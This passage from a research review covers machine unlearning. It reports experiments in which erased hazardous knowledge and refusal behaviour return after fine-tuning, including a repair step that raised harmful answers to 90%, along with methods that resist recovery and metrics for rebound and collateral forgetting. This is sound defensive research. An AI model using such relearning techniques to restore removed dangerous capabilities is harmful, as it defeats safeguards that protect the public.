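where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose relearning lasts long enough to reverse 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 2%. The formula assumes that the relearning text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set. This is the weakness of the shared-direction example, in which repairing a few neighbours also restored the target.

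Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant directions from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss, a technique they call MCU. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design, sometimes together with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the originals. The table gives accuracy in percent.

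| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after relearning other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

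The best combination kept accuracy after relearning fairly close to guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by only 1 to 4 points, and adding it to CIR lowered accuracy by another 6 points. The results are stronger evidence for avoiding dominant directions than for MCU by itself.

### A theory of reversal during fine-tuning

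In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) offer a theory of why fine-tuning is so easy to reverse. They studied behaviours such as safe replies and positive sentiment rather than unlearned facts, but suggest that the theory may also explain relearning after unlearning.

Let *S* be the probability that a model's reply has the trained quality, such as being safe. In the theory, each step of fine-tuning changes *S* through a "driving force" from the new training data and a "rebound force" from the model's existing distribution of replies. In the simplest case, where training on one word doesn't affect any other, the rebound force is

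$$-S\sum_i p_i^2+(1-S)\sum_j q_j^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of each safe reply, given that the reply is safe, and $q_j$ is the equivalent for unsafe replies. If *S* is 0.9, the first term is −0.9 when the model always gives the same safe reply, but only −0.09 when it chooses equally among ten. A behaviour that relies on one stock phrase should therefore be easier to undo, which fits Yoon's finding that varied wording makes unlearning last longer.

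Huang and colleagues tested this by training models to give safe replies, which ranged from a fixed template for some models to a variety of styles for others, and then fine-tuning them on other data. Models trained on less varied replies lost their safe behaviour faster from the same starting level, even when the other data had nothing to do with safety. The results agree with the theory's general predictions, but the experiments did not measure the two forces.

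In another experiment, researchers trained models on a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed it until the scores matched the starting level, and trained it again. Models with longer initial training relearned it faster. This effect, called savings, shows that a model can keep a trace of earlier training that its current behaviour doesn't reveal.

### A method that resists relearning

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report much less recovery. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set and to keep its original answers to questions from the retain set. It measures error on both sets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions that has a fixed upper limit. This also makes the model change more slowly at first. If the model gives the first word of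 the new answer a probability of 1%, the initial push toward that word is about 40 times weaker than with a more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The slower start leaves time for training on the retain set to counteract unwanted changes.

They tested the method on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed every paraphrase of the question, both with and without other questions and answers in the prompt. By this measure, Llama 3.2 3B could answer 76% of the questions before unlearning. The table shows the percentage it could answer afterwards.

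| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL divergence | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In a harder test, the model relearned two of the five topics and answered questions about the other three. It got 5% right after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. The answers are names, places and dates that the model could hardly guess or infer from the two topics it relearned, so the 15% suggests that some knowledge survived, though far less than with the methods Deeb and Roger tested.

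JensUn lowered accuracy on retained questions from 60.1% to 56.0% and on MMLU from 59.6% to 57.7%. The quality of the model's ordinary answers hardly changed. Forgetting was less complete on RWKU, the benchmark about real people. After unlearning 20 people at once, the model could still answer 17% of the direct questions about them. Singh and colleagues tested models with up to eight billion parameters, so the method may work differently on larger ones.

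It is unclear why unlearning with JensUn lasts. Training a model to say "No idea" seems like suppression, and Yoon and colleagues found that refusal training was especially easy to reverse. The unlearning may last because Singh and colleagues included five paraphrases of each question during unlearning, much as Yoon's remedy does. Or JensUn may hide facts in a way that relearning doesn't easily uncover. Comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without those facts would help to distinguish hiding from removal.

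Low recovery can also result from general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied relearning to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points on hazardous questions, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some others regained little only because unlearning had ruined the model in general. JensUn's scores on retained questions rule out this explanation for its low recovery.

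### Training a fresh network on the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show most clearly that matching outputs is not enough to remove knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the retrained reference, on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They did the same with a randomly initialized network.

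The formerly bilingual model, the fresh network and the English-only model now behaved alike. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

*SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines the goal of unlearning as matching a retrained model's outputs. The formerly bilingual model would nearly meet that definition, even though its weights still gave it a head start in Korean.

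To make unlearned skills harder to relearn, Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then trained a randomly initialized network to copy that model's outputs, a process called distillation. The copies relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases about as slowly as the retrained reference model. The result depends on how well the initial unlearning works. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep, and its copy resisted relearning less than the other copies did.

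The drawback is the cost of training a new network. A cheaper version, UNDO, only partly erases the old weights before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α determines how much of the old network to replace. A small α takes less computing power but leaves more of the old knowledge. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained model while using 60–80% of the computing power needed for retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires labels for all of it. For a company that already distils its large models into smaller ones, UNDO could add little computation.

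### Internal traces of forgotten material

Researchers can infer a trace from its effects on relearning, but they can also look for one in a model's representations. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with three sets of similar questions from TOFU: those the model had unlearned, those it was meant to keep, and those it had never seen. After unlearning, the kept and never-seen questions still had similar representations, while the unlearned ones formed a separate cluster. The separation tended to be clearer when unlearning was more effective.

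The network distinguished the forgotten questions from other unfamiliar questions, which a model that had never encountered them should not do. When the experimenters added a forgotten question to an ordinary one, the representation of the whole prompt moved toward the cluster of forgotten questions, and the model became worse at answering the ordinary question too. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent turns forgotten material into a signal for the model to respond as if it lacked knowledge. This follows from the method, which rewards errors whenever such material appears in the prompt.

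A separate cluster is evidence that the model differs from a retrained one, but it does not show that the model still stores the answers. Unlearning itself could have taught the model to treat these questions differently, even if it had also destroyed the answers. Knowledge can also remain when tests of the representations fail to find it. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers applied to the representations of RMU models do not find the forgotten knowledge, although carefully written prompts can still draw it out. It therefore takes a test like relearning to show whether the facts are still there.

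A test of whether a model retains unlearned knowledge must not supply the answer itself. Ren and colleagues cite work on adjusting a prompt's numerical representation until the model gives a particular reply. This can make a model produce text it has never seen, so getting the reply would not show that the model remembered anything.

### Erased concepts in image generators

Erased concepts can also return in image generators, sometimes by accident. Companies often update these models by alternating between fine-tuning and erasure. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning two versions of Stable Diffusion on seemingly unrelated images could bring back previously erased concepts, which they call "concept resurgence". *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that light fine-tuning restored erased objects at high visual quality. It concludes that two common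 erasure methods mostly block the route from the prompt to the concept.

How easily a concept returns depends on both the concept and the erasure method. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the researchers tested two versions of a method called *ESD*, which change different parts of the network. ESD-U changes weights that ordinary fine-tuning also changes, and fine-tuning on only 50 images reversed its erasure of golf balls. Van Gogh's style took more images to return. The style did not return after erasure with ESD-X, which changes only the weights connecting the prompt to the picture. The researchers suggest that objects need changes to fewer weights than styles do, and that fine-tuning reverses an erasure most easily when both act on the same weights. This resembles Xiao's explanation for language models, but a comparison of one object with one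 style can't establish a general rule.

The same experiments show why researchers need to test a model before fine-tuning it. Another method, UCE, had failed to erase golf balls, which still appeared 80% of the time. Their presence after fine-tuning would therefore not have been a revival.

When a model is fine-tuned on the erased concept itself, some of the concept's return may be new learning. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) erased Van Gogh's style from several models and then fine-tuned them on pictures in that style. After erasure with the method CeFlune, the share of generated pictures in which a detector found the style rose from 1% to 93.5% after 50 steps of fine-tuning and to 100% after 100. After erasure with AdvUnlearn, it rose only from 8% to 27.5%, which shows that some erasures are harder to reverse than others.

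*Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found that erased concepts returned after later fine-tuning. Its method, SHACE, reduced this recovery while preserving the model's ability to generate other things.

### Whether any of these results is a rebound

Huang and colleagues use "rebound" for what this report calls recovery. Detecting a true rebound requires a comparison with a copy of the model that had the same further training but no unlearning, and few of these experiments included one.

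| Study | What the relearned model was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | The original model after the same relearning | Recovery close to the original level |
| Hu and colleagues | The original model without relearning | Recovery, with no test for rebound |
| Yoon and colleagues | The unlearned model before relearning | Recovery, with no test for rebound |
| Xiao and colleagues | The original model without relearning | Recovery, below the original level |
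| Singh and colleagues | The original model without relearning | Slight recovery with JensUn |
| Huang and colleagues | Models with less initial training | Savings |
| Lee and colleagues | A model that never learned the skill | Savings |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | The model after erasure | Recovery, with no test for rebound |

None of these studies demonstrates a rebound. The closest result is Lee's, in which the formerly bilingual model overtook the English-only model when both trained on Korean. But the English-only model had never learned Korean, so a test for a rebound would instead compare the formerly bilingual model with the original bilingual model given the same extra training.

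Deeb and Roger's design could have detected a rebound, but accuracy returned only close to its original level. The test would not have been sensitive in every case, because a model that already answers 98% of questions about a set of birthdays correctly has almost no room to improve.

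## Experiments in which language models are told to avoid a concept

A prompt such as "Do not mention sheep" resembles the white bear instruction more than unlearning does, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The ban works only while it is in the model's input. Researchers have measured whether such a ban makes the forbidden word more probable, and whether the concept is still detectable inside the model when the model doesn't output the word.

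### Naming a concept and forbidding it

A prompt that forbids a word usually has to name it, and naming a word can make a model more likely to use it. Models often repeat words from their input, and every word in a prompt produces a representation that later steps can use. A ban that worked as intended would therefore probably still leave some trace of the concept.

To show that suppression itself causes a rebound, an experimenter needs to compare a prompt that forbids a word with one that mentions it in passing. Suppose a model writing about a farm has a 5% chance of mentioning sheep if the prompt doesn't name them, a 12% chance if the prompt says in passing that the farmer's sister once kept sheep, and an 8% chance if the prompt forbids the word. The ban seems to have backfired compared with no mention, but the chance is lower than with the passing mention, so forbidding the word reduced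 the effect of naming it.

The white bear experiments of Wegner and colleagues had this control built in, since the comparison group had heard of the bear too.

### ReboundBench

Mann, Saxena and colleagues built ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts, for *Don't Think of the White Bear*. Each prompt gives a topic, forbids a word and then includes up to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) of distracting text. One example asks for a text about farm animals, forbids *sheep*, and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The distracting text is either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or a repetition of what was already in the prompt.

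They measured how probable the forbidden word was as the next word in nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their main score is

$$\Delta(\ell)=\log_2 p(\text{forbidden}\mid \ell)-\mu_{\text{base}}$$

where ℓ ranks the length of the distracting text from 0 to 1, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average of the same logarithm for the longest 5% of texts. A score of 3 means that the word is eight times as probable as it is after the longest texts. Mann and colleagues call any positive score a rebound, on the assumption that the ban has lost its force by the end of a long text.

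Scores were positive soon after the ban in almost every model. Related text reportedly produced the strongest effect and repetition the weakest, but the results for individual models are less uniform. When the positive scores are summed over all lengths, related text had the largest total in five of the nine models, and repetition had the smallest in six. In Llama 3 8B Instruct the totals were 2.8 for related text and 0.3 for repetition, but in Bloom they were 4.3 and 4.4. Repetition usually weakened the effect, but it turned the effect into suppression only in GPT-OSS-20B.

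The paper's summary also says that longer text intensified the rebound, but its detailed results show the reverse. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and text type, the effect had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the texts. The score must also average zero for the longest texts, because they define the baseline.

This baseline doesn't support rebound in the strict sense, because the prompts used to compute it contain the same ban. The score shows only that the forbidden word is more probable shortly after the ban than long after it. A model that ignored the ban and tended to repeat recent words would produce the same pattern. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, were not trained to follow instructions, so a ban may affect them much like any other sentence containing the word. GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to follow instructions, showed little or no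 effect.

Mann and colleagues also defined a score that compares each prompt containing a ban with a matching prompt without one, but they report their results with the other score. Even that comparison would not separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it.

They then looked for the attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct that affect the probability of the forbidden word. The model has about a thousand of these components, each of which selects which earlier words to draw information from. Disabling them one at a time showed that 27% of the heads raised the forbidden word's probability, 30% lowered it and 44% did neither. Only 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. The strongest suppressing heads were mostly in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifying ones in layers 12 to 17. A few heads changed the word's score by as much as 4 logits, which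 multiplies or divides its odds by about 55.

Mann and colleagues interpret this as early suppression that later heads partly undo. But a head that copies words from the input would raise the forbidden word's probability after any mention of it. To link these heads to suppression, an experimenter would also have to disable them after a neutral mention of the word.

### Bans compared with no ban

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that each called for one obvious word, such as "The capital of France is ___". Rana measured the word's probability with and without an instruction not to use it.

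The ban failed more often when the word was originally more probable. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when the original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. In most failures on the high-probability prompts, the ban lowered the word's probability too little. The average drop was 19 percentage points where the ban failed, compared with 90 where it worked.

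The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in about 16% of prompts. This happened in 27% of failures, where the model's most probable answer broke the ban, and in 13% of successes, where it didn't. When the word was improbable before the ban, its probability rose by an average of 41 percentage points in the 62 failures and fell by an average of 2 in the 942 successes. Across all these prompts the changes nearly cancel, so banning an unlikely word made little difference on average but occasionally made the word much more likely. The 41-point rise partly reflects selection, because a prompt could count as a failure only if the forbidden word ended up probable.

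These increases are above the level with no ban. None of the ReboundBench scores establish an increase above that level. The increases may still come from naming the word. Rana suggests forbidding a category instead ("Do not mention any cities"), but didn't test it.

Rana's work also shows why studies should examine successes as closely as failures. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain why some bans fail.

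Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *Don't Say It!*, using 194 cards from the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. When the models weren't told the forbidden words, only 25–34% of their descriptions avoided those words and followed the other rules. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, Gemma 3 4B followed all the rules in 91% of its descriptions. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 97% when it could reason before answering and in 72% when it couldn't. On average, the bans greatly reduced use of the forbidden words, even though the prompt named them.

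Candussio and colleagues also tried suppressing the concepts without naming them. They identified a direction in Gemma's representations for each forbidden word and pushed the representations away from the average of those directions as the model wrote. This raised the share of valid descriptions from 34% to 56%, a much smaller increase than the prompt produced. Gemma was better at guessing the targets from these descriptions than from the prompted ones, perhaps because many of these descriptions contained forbidden words.

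### Detecting a forbidden concept inside a model

A model that obeys a ban may still represent the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested this in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's representations:

$$f(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here *h* is the representation, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from examples, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. They trained each concept's probe on texts that expressed the concept and similar texts that did not. They then applied the probes to prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", given alone, with "Include white bear in the description", or with "Do not mention white bear". The main tests used 17 concepts and Llama 3.1 8B.

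The table gives average probe scores. Scores in the first three rows come from the positions of words associated with the concept, and scores in the fourth row come from the last position. Layer 0 is the input before the network processes it.

| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
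| 3 (last position) | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

In general, a concept was easiest to detect when the prompt requested it, slightly harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when the prompt did not mention it. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore say they did not find the strong form of the white bear effect, in which the forbidden concept would be easiest to detect.

The scores at layer 0 show how much the probe's scores depend on the prompt's wording. They are equal for forbidden and requested concepts because the concept's name is the same in both prompts and the model has not yet combined it with the words around it. The prompt's wording may also explain the exception in the last row. The ban ends with the words "white bear", while the request ends with "in the description", so the last position is closer to the concept's name in the ban.

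To reduce the influence of names, Ramnauth and Scassellati also forbade concepts by description, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". They ran this version on Llama, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. In all three models, forbidden concepts scored higher than absent ones and lower than requested ones. The average scores in Llama were 0.14 for absent, 0.55 for forbidden and 0.77 for requested concepts. But a description also evokes the concept, so a detectable trace still doesn't imply an ironic process.

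The effects on the models' writing are uncertain too. The paper reports that no answers named the concept under a direct ban, compared with 10% without one. But it excluded answers that broke the ban, and 33 of the 408 answers are missing. If all 33 broke the ban, the true rate was 8%, close to the rate without a ban. The remaining answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts without a ban (0.284 against 0.275 on a similarity scale). Answers written under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, were closer still (0.299), so the small increase is not good evidence that the forbidden concept itself leaked into the text.

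### Thinking about one thing while writing another

In Anthropic's experiments, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as *aquariums*. As each model wrote, Lindsey measured how closely its internal activity aligned with a direction representing that word. Because the sentence was unrelated, the word itself was not at the positions examined.

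The alignment was stronger after "think" than after "don't think" in every model. In most models it was also stronger after "don't think" than for unrelated words the prompt hadn't named. The difference between the two instructions shrank or disappeared when the prompt said only "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", so the difference depended on an instruction and not just on a negative word. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the alignment had faded by the last layer, where the model selects its next word, but in the Claude 3 models it persisted there.

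Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found a similar difference in Gemma 3 27B, which also accepts images. For 95–99% of 150 concepts, the model's later layers represented the concept more strongly after "imagine" than after "do not think about" while it wrote a fixed sentence about a photograph. Both instructions named the concept, and the model wrote the same words, so neither the mention of the concept nor the output can explain the difference.

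These comparisons show that instructions can alter a model's representations, but they don't show what a ban adds to a mention. An Anthropic follow-up, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), included that control. Its researchers calculated, for every word in the vocabulary, the direction in a Claude model's internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. While the model copied a sentence, they checked whether the target's direction ever ranked first. They used five to eight wordings of each instruction:

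| Instruction | How often the target appeared |
|---|---|
| None, and the prompt doesn't name the target | Almost never |
| "X is irrelevant to this task" | Sometimes, but well below a plain mention |
| "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as after a plain mention |
| The prompt names X without an instruction | In most trials |
| "Concentrate on X while you write" | Somewhat more often than after a plain mention |

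This pattern held when the task was to think of an item from a category or to do mental arithmetic. The results were less regular for the third kind of task, silently counting characters.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the result to the white bear effect because a forbidden concept is much more active than one the prompt never mentions. Most of that difference comes from simply mentioning the concept. Forbidding the concept did not suppress it much or make it more active than simply mentioning it did, so there was no sign of rebound in the strict sense. The measure still had some room to show a rebound, because the instruction to "concentrate" raised the rate further. Calling the concept irrelevant did suppress it, so the wording of an instruction matters even when every version names the concept.

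### Monitoring and mental load

Ironic process theory holds that a suppressed thought returns because people automatically check for it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) proposes the same mechanism for models. It argues that a model told not to reveal an answer must keep representing it to avoid it, which ties the model's reasoning more closely to the answer. This is plausible, but the prompt alone could also produce a lasting representation, without any checking.

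The most suggestive evidence for monitoring comes from another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy a sentence without thinking about one of 40 concepts. While it copied, directions for words beginning with "fail" became prominent in 93% of trials, and the direction for "damn" did in 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

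The researchers tentatively describe this as a trace of self-monitoring. But the forbidden concept was prominent in nearly every trial, so they had few successful suppressions to compare with the failures. The words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure to follow it. Even if the model does register a failure, that wouldn't show that monitoring caused the failure.

The theory also predicts that a demanding task will make suppressed thoughts more frequent. Mann and colleagues instead found that the forbidden word became *less* probable as they increased "cognitive load", their term for the length of the distracting text. This is only loosely comparable to the human case, because a person who has to remember a string of digits must keep working on a second task, while the models did not have to do anything with the extra text. Text related to a word such as *sheep*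 may also make that word more probable whether or not the prompt forbids it.

Candussio and colleagues' results offer another rough comparison. When GPT-OSS-20B could not reason first, it followed the rules less often, but still far more often than with no ban. Less computation weakened suppression but did not make it backfire. A closer test would give a model a second task of varying difficulty and compare a forbidden word with one the prompt only mentioned.

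Such a test should also lift the ban at some point, because Wegner's students showed their rebound after they had stopped suppressing the thought. In these experiments on models, the ban was never lifted, so they correspond only to the period of suppression.

### Prompts and changed weights

Banning a word in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the ban restores the original model exactly. The model's return to using the word is therefore not evidence about whether unlearning removes knowledge. A ban can distort the current answer, but it can't cause lasting collateral forgetting.

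After unlearning, by contrast, the prompt doesn't have to name what the model should avoid, so there is no direct equivalent of a trace that comes from naming it. Internal traces can remain after unlearning too, but they come from changes to the weights or from knowledge those changes didn't remove. So if banning a word raises its probability, that isn't evidence that an unlearned fact will rebound, and a ban that works well doesn't show that unlearning would.

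The prompt experiments show that a model can represent a concept clearly while leaving it out of its answer. The same may be true after refusal training, which resembles building a permanent ban into the weights.

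## How to measure off-target damage and recovery

A model may still represent a concept that no longer appears in its answers, and it may do well on a general test despite having lost much of what it learned about one subject. An experiment on unlearning therefore has to test related concepts as well as the target, and test the target again after further training. Psychologists have already worked out many of the controls. Machine-learning researchers can add one that psychologists lack, a copy of the model that never learned the target.

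Damage and recovery should be measured in the same experiment because repairing the damage can bring back what was suppressed. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, made Mistral-7B unlearn harmful answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances until it gave none. They then fine-tuned it on harmless questions that it had become bad at answering. Two versions of this repair restored the quality of answers near the target to about its old level, but the share of harmful answers to the original prompts rose from zero to 10% with one version and to 90% with the other. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports separate scores, for 13 methods of erasing concepts from image generators, for how well neighbouring concepts survive and how often the erased concept returns indirectly.

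### Why an average hides damage near the target

Suppose 3% of the questions in a general test concern subjects close to the target. If accuracy on those questions falls by 30 points and nothing else changes, the average falls by 0.9 points, which looks like noise.

Ko and colleagues found a similar contrast in Zephyr-7B after it unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%. They also had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set, and removed any that could be answered from the forget set. Another model graded Zephyr's answers to the remaining 105 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5. No answer received a 1 before unlearning, but 46% did afterward, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish.

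These questions were open-ended, whereas MMLU is multiple choice, so the format could explain some of the contrast. It can't explain most of the contrast, because the model's score on MT-Bench, a general test with open-ended questions, fell only from 7.3 to 7.0.

Ko and colleagues trained a program to search for harmless prompts that the unlearned model would answer badly, and 98.7% of the answers to the resulting prompts received a 1. Because they kept only prompts that produced very bad answers, this figure shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. To estimate a rate, an experimenter has to choose the prompts before seeing the unlearned model's answers.

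Researchers still use average scores to measure off-target damage. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), released in November, uses an average MMLU score to summarise what its models retain after unlearning hazardous knowledge, although the paper focuses on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

### What the main benchmarks sample

Four benchmarks dominate research on unlearning in language models. They define the target differently, and none gives a full curve of damage against distance from it.

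| Benchmark | Target | Knowledge to keep | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Other invented authors, real authors, general facts | Yes |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | General knowledge and fluency | No |
| MUSE | News articles and books | Retained material, without levels of distance | Yes, mainly for its privacy test |
| RWKU | 200 famous people | Linked subjects and general abilities | No |

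*TOFU* comes closest to grading neighbours by distance. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them before making the models unlearn some of the authors. They call the three kinds of retained knowledge a "gradient of relevance", but combine the results into one score. The model learned about the invented authors recently, from one set of questions, but learned about real authors during its main training. *TOFU* also measures the probability of the full answer for the invented authors, while for the other two kinds it compares the right answer with listed alternatives. A difference between the kinds could therefore come from distance, training or the measure used.

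The WMDP benchmark of Li and colleagues has no set of neighbours. Yoon and colleagues point out that it measures whether a capability has weakened, not whether the influence of particular training data is gone, so it doesn't define which data to leave out when retraining a reference model.

For *MUSE* (2024), GPT-4 wrote questions that a reader could answer from a given excerpt but not from common knowledge. These questions are good for testing whether a model remembers a text, because a model that never read it should do badly, but they reveal little about damage to nearby subjects. Yoon and colleagues report that MUSE compares the unlearned model with a retrained one when it tests for privacy leaks, but when it tests for memorised text and facts, it treats less overlap with the correct answer as better.

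*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) samples neighbours most thoroughly, with 11,379 questions about subjects linked from famous people's Wikipedia pages. It also has 13,131 questions about the people themselves, more than half of which are adversarial, meaning they are worded to draw out knowledge the model seems to have lost. RWKU still puts all the neighbours into one group, so it can show that related knowledge has suffered but not how far the damage extends.

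### The original model or a retrained one

Dolgova and Stich define collateral forgetting by comparison with a retrained reference, so losses that retraining would also cause don't count.

If the forget set is tiny, the choice between this reference and the original model matters little for neighbours, because leaving 50 articles out of the main training would hardly alter what a model knows about anything else. The choice matters a great deal when the forget set covers a whole subject. A model that had never read about viruses, for example, would also know less about the immune system.

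Forgetting of the target also needs a reference point, since a model can forget too much. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, using a score that is higher when the model shows less knowledge of the target. A model retrained without the target data scored 0.31, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 0.32. GradDiff had the highest score, 0.97, but was furthest from the retrained model.

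Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, compared whole distributions of outputs instead of single answers. They had the unlearned model and the reference model each generate text, then calculated how probable each model's text was under the other. Methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual tests failed to match the reference, and many left the model further from it than it had been before unlearning.

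Where retraining costs too much, an experimenter can use one of several substitutes that Yoon and colleagues suggest:

- **Repeating one stage of training.** If the model learned the target during fine-tuning, the experimenter can repeat only the fine-tuning without the forget set, as TOFU does. This is a proper retrained reference for that stage, but it can't help with knowledge from the main training.
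- **Using an earlier copy.** A copy saved before the target data entered training has never seen them. It also lacks everything the model learned later, so it works best when the data came near the end.
- **Retraining a smaller model.** Training small models with and without the forget set gives an estimate of how much neighbours would suffer anyway. A larger model might infer more from the remaining text, so the estimate may not carry over exactly.

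Without any of these, the loss compared with the original model still gives an upper limit on collateral forgetting, as long as leaving out the target data would not have improved performance on the neighbours.

### Three quantities

Let *N* be accuracy on neighbours and *T* accuracy on the target. The subscripts *O*, *U* and *R* stand for the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference, and a plus sign marks the same model after identical later training. Then

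$$\text{collateral forgetting} = N_R - N_U$$

$$\text{excess recovery} = (T_{U+}-T_U)-(T_{R+}-T_R)$$

$$\text{rebound} = T_{U+}-T_{O+}$$

A positive value of the last quantity counts as a rebound. In the following invented example, the later training covers some facts from the forget set and the test covers others.

| Model | Neighbours | Target before later training | Target after later training |
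|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 90% | 91% |
| Unlearned | 73% | 30% | 75% |
| Retrained reference | 82% | 28% | 40% |

Scores on the neighbours fell 12 points during unlearning. The reference scores 3 points lower than the original on them, so 3 of the 12 points would have been lost anyway and the other 9 are collateral forgetting.

On the target, the unlearned model looks almost perfect at first, because it scores 30% and the reference scores 28%. Later training raises the unlearned model's score by 45 points and the reference's by 12. The reference never learned the tested facts, so its gain must come from things like practice with the format or hints in the other facts. The remaining 33 points of the unlearned model's gain are excess recovery, which corresponds to savings in research on human memory, and are evidence that the model had kept some trace of the target.

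The unlearned model has recovered strongly, to 75%. This is still 16 points below the 91% of the model that never unlearned anything, so there is no rebound.

Excess recovery can mislead if the unlearned model starts well below the reference. Suppose heavy unlearning had cut its accuracy to 5%, and later training raised it to 40%, the same as the reference. It would have gained 35 points against the reference's 12, an apparent excess of 23, yet it would be no more accurate than a model that had never seen the target. The extra gain might only mean that it had started answering again. Experimenters should therefore also report the gap between the final scores, which is 35 points in the main example and zero in this one.

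Dorna and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference. They divide the reference's gain by the unlearned model's gain and cap the result at 1, which means that the unlearned model relearns no faster than the reference. In the main example, the ratio is 12/45, or 0.27. Ratios are easier to compare across scoring methods, but they are unstable when both gains are small. If the reference gained 1 point and the unlearned model gained 2, the ratio would be 0.5, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

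Experiments on people can use the same three quantities with weaker references:

| Quantity | Comparison in people |
|---|---|
| Collateral forgetting | Neighbours of suppressed words against baseline words of equal difficulty |
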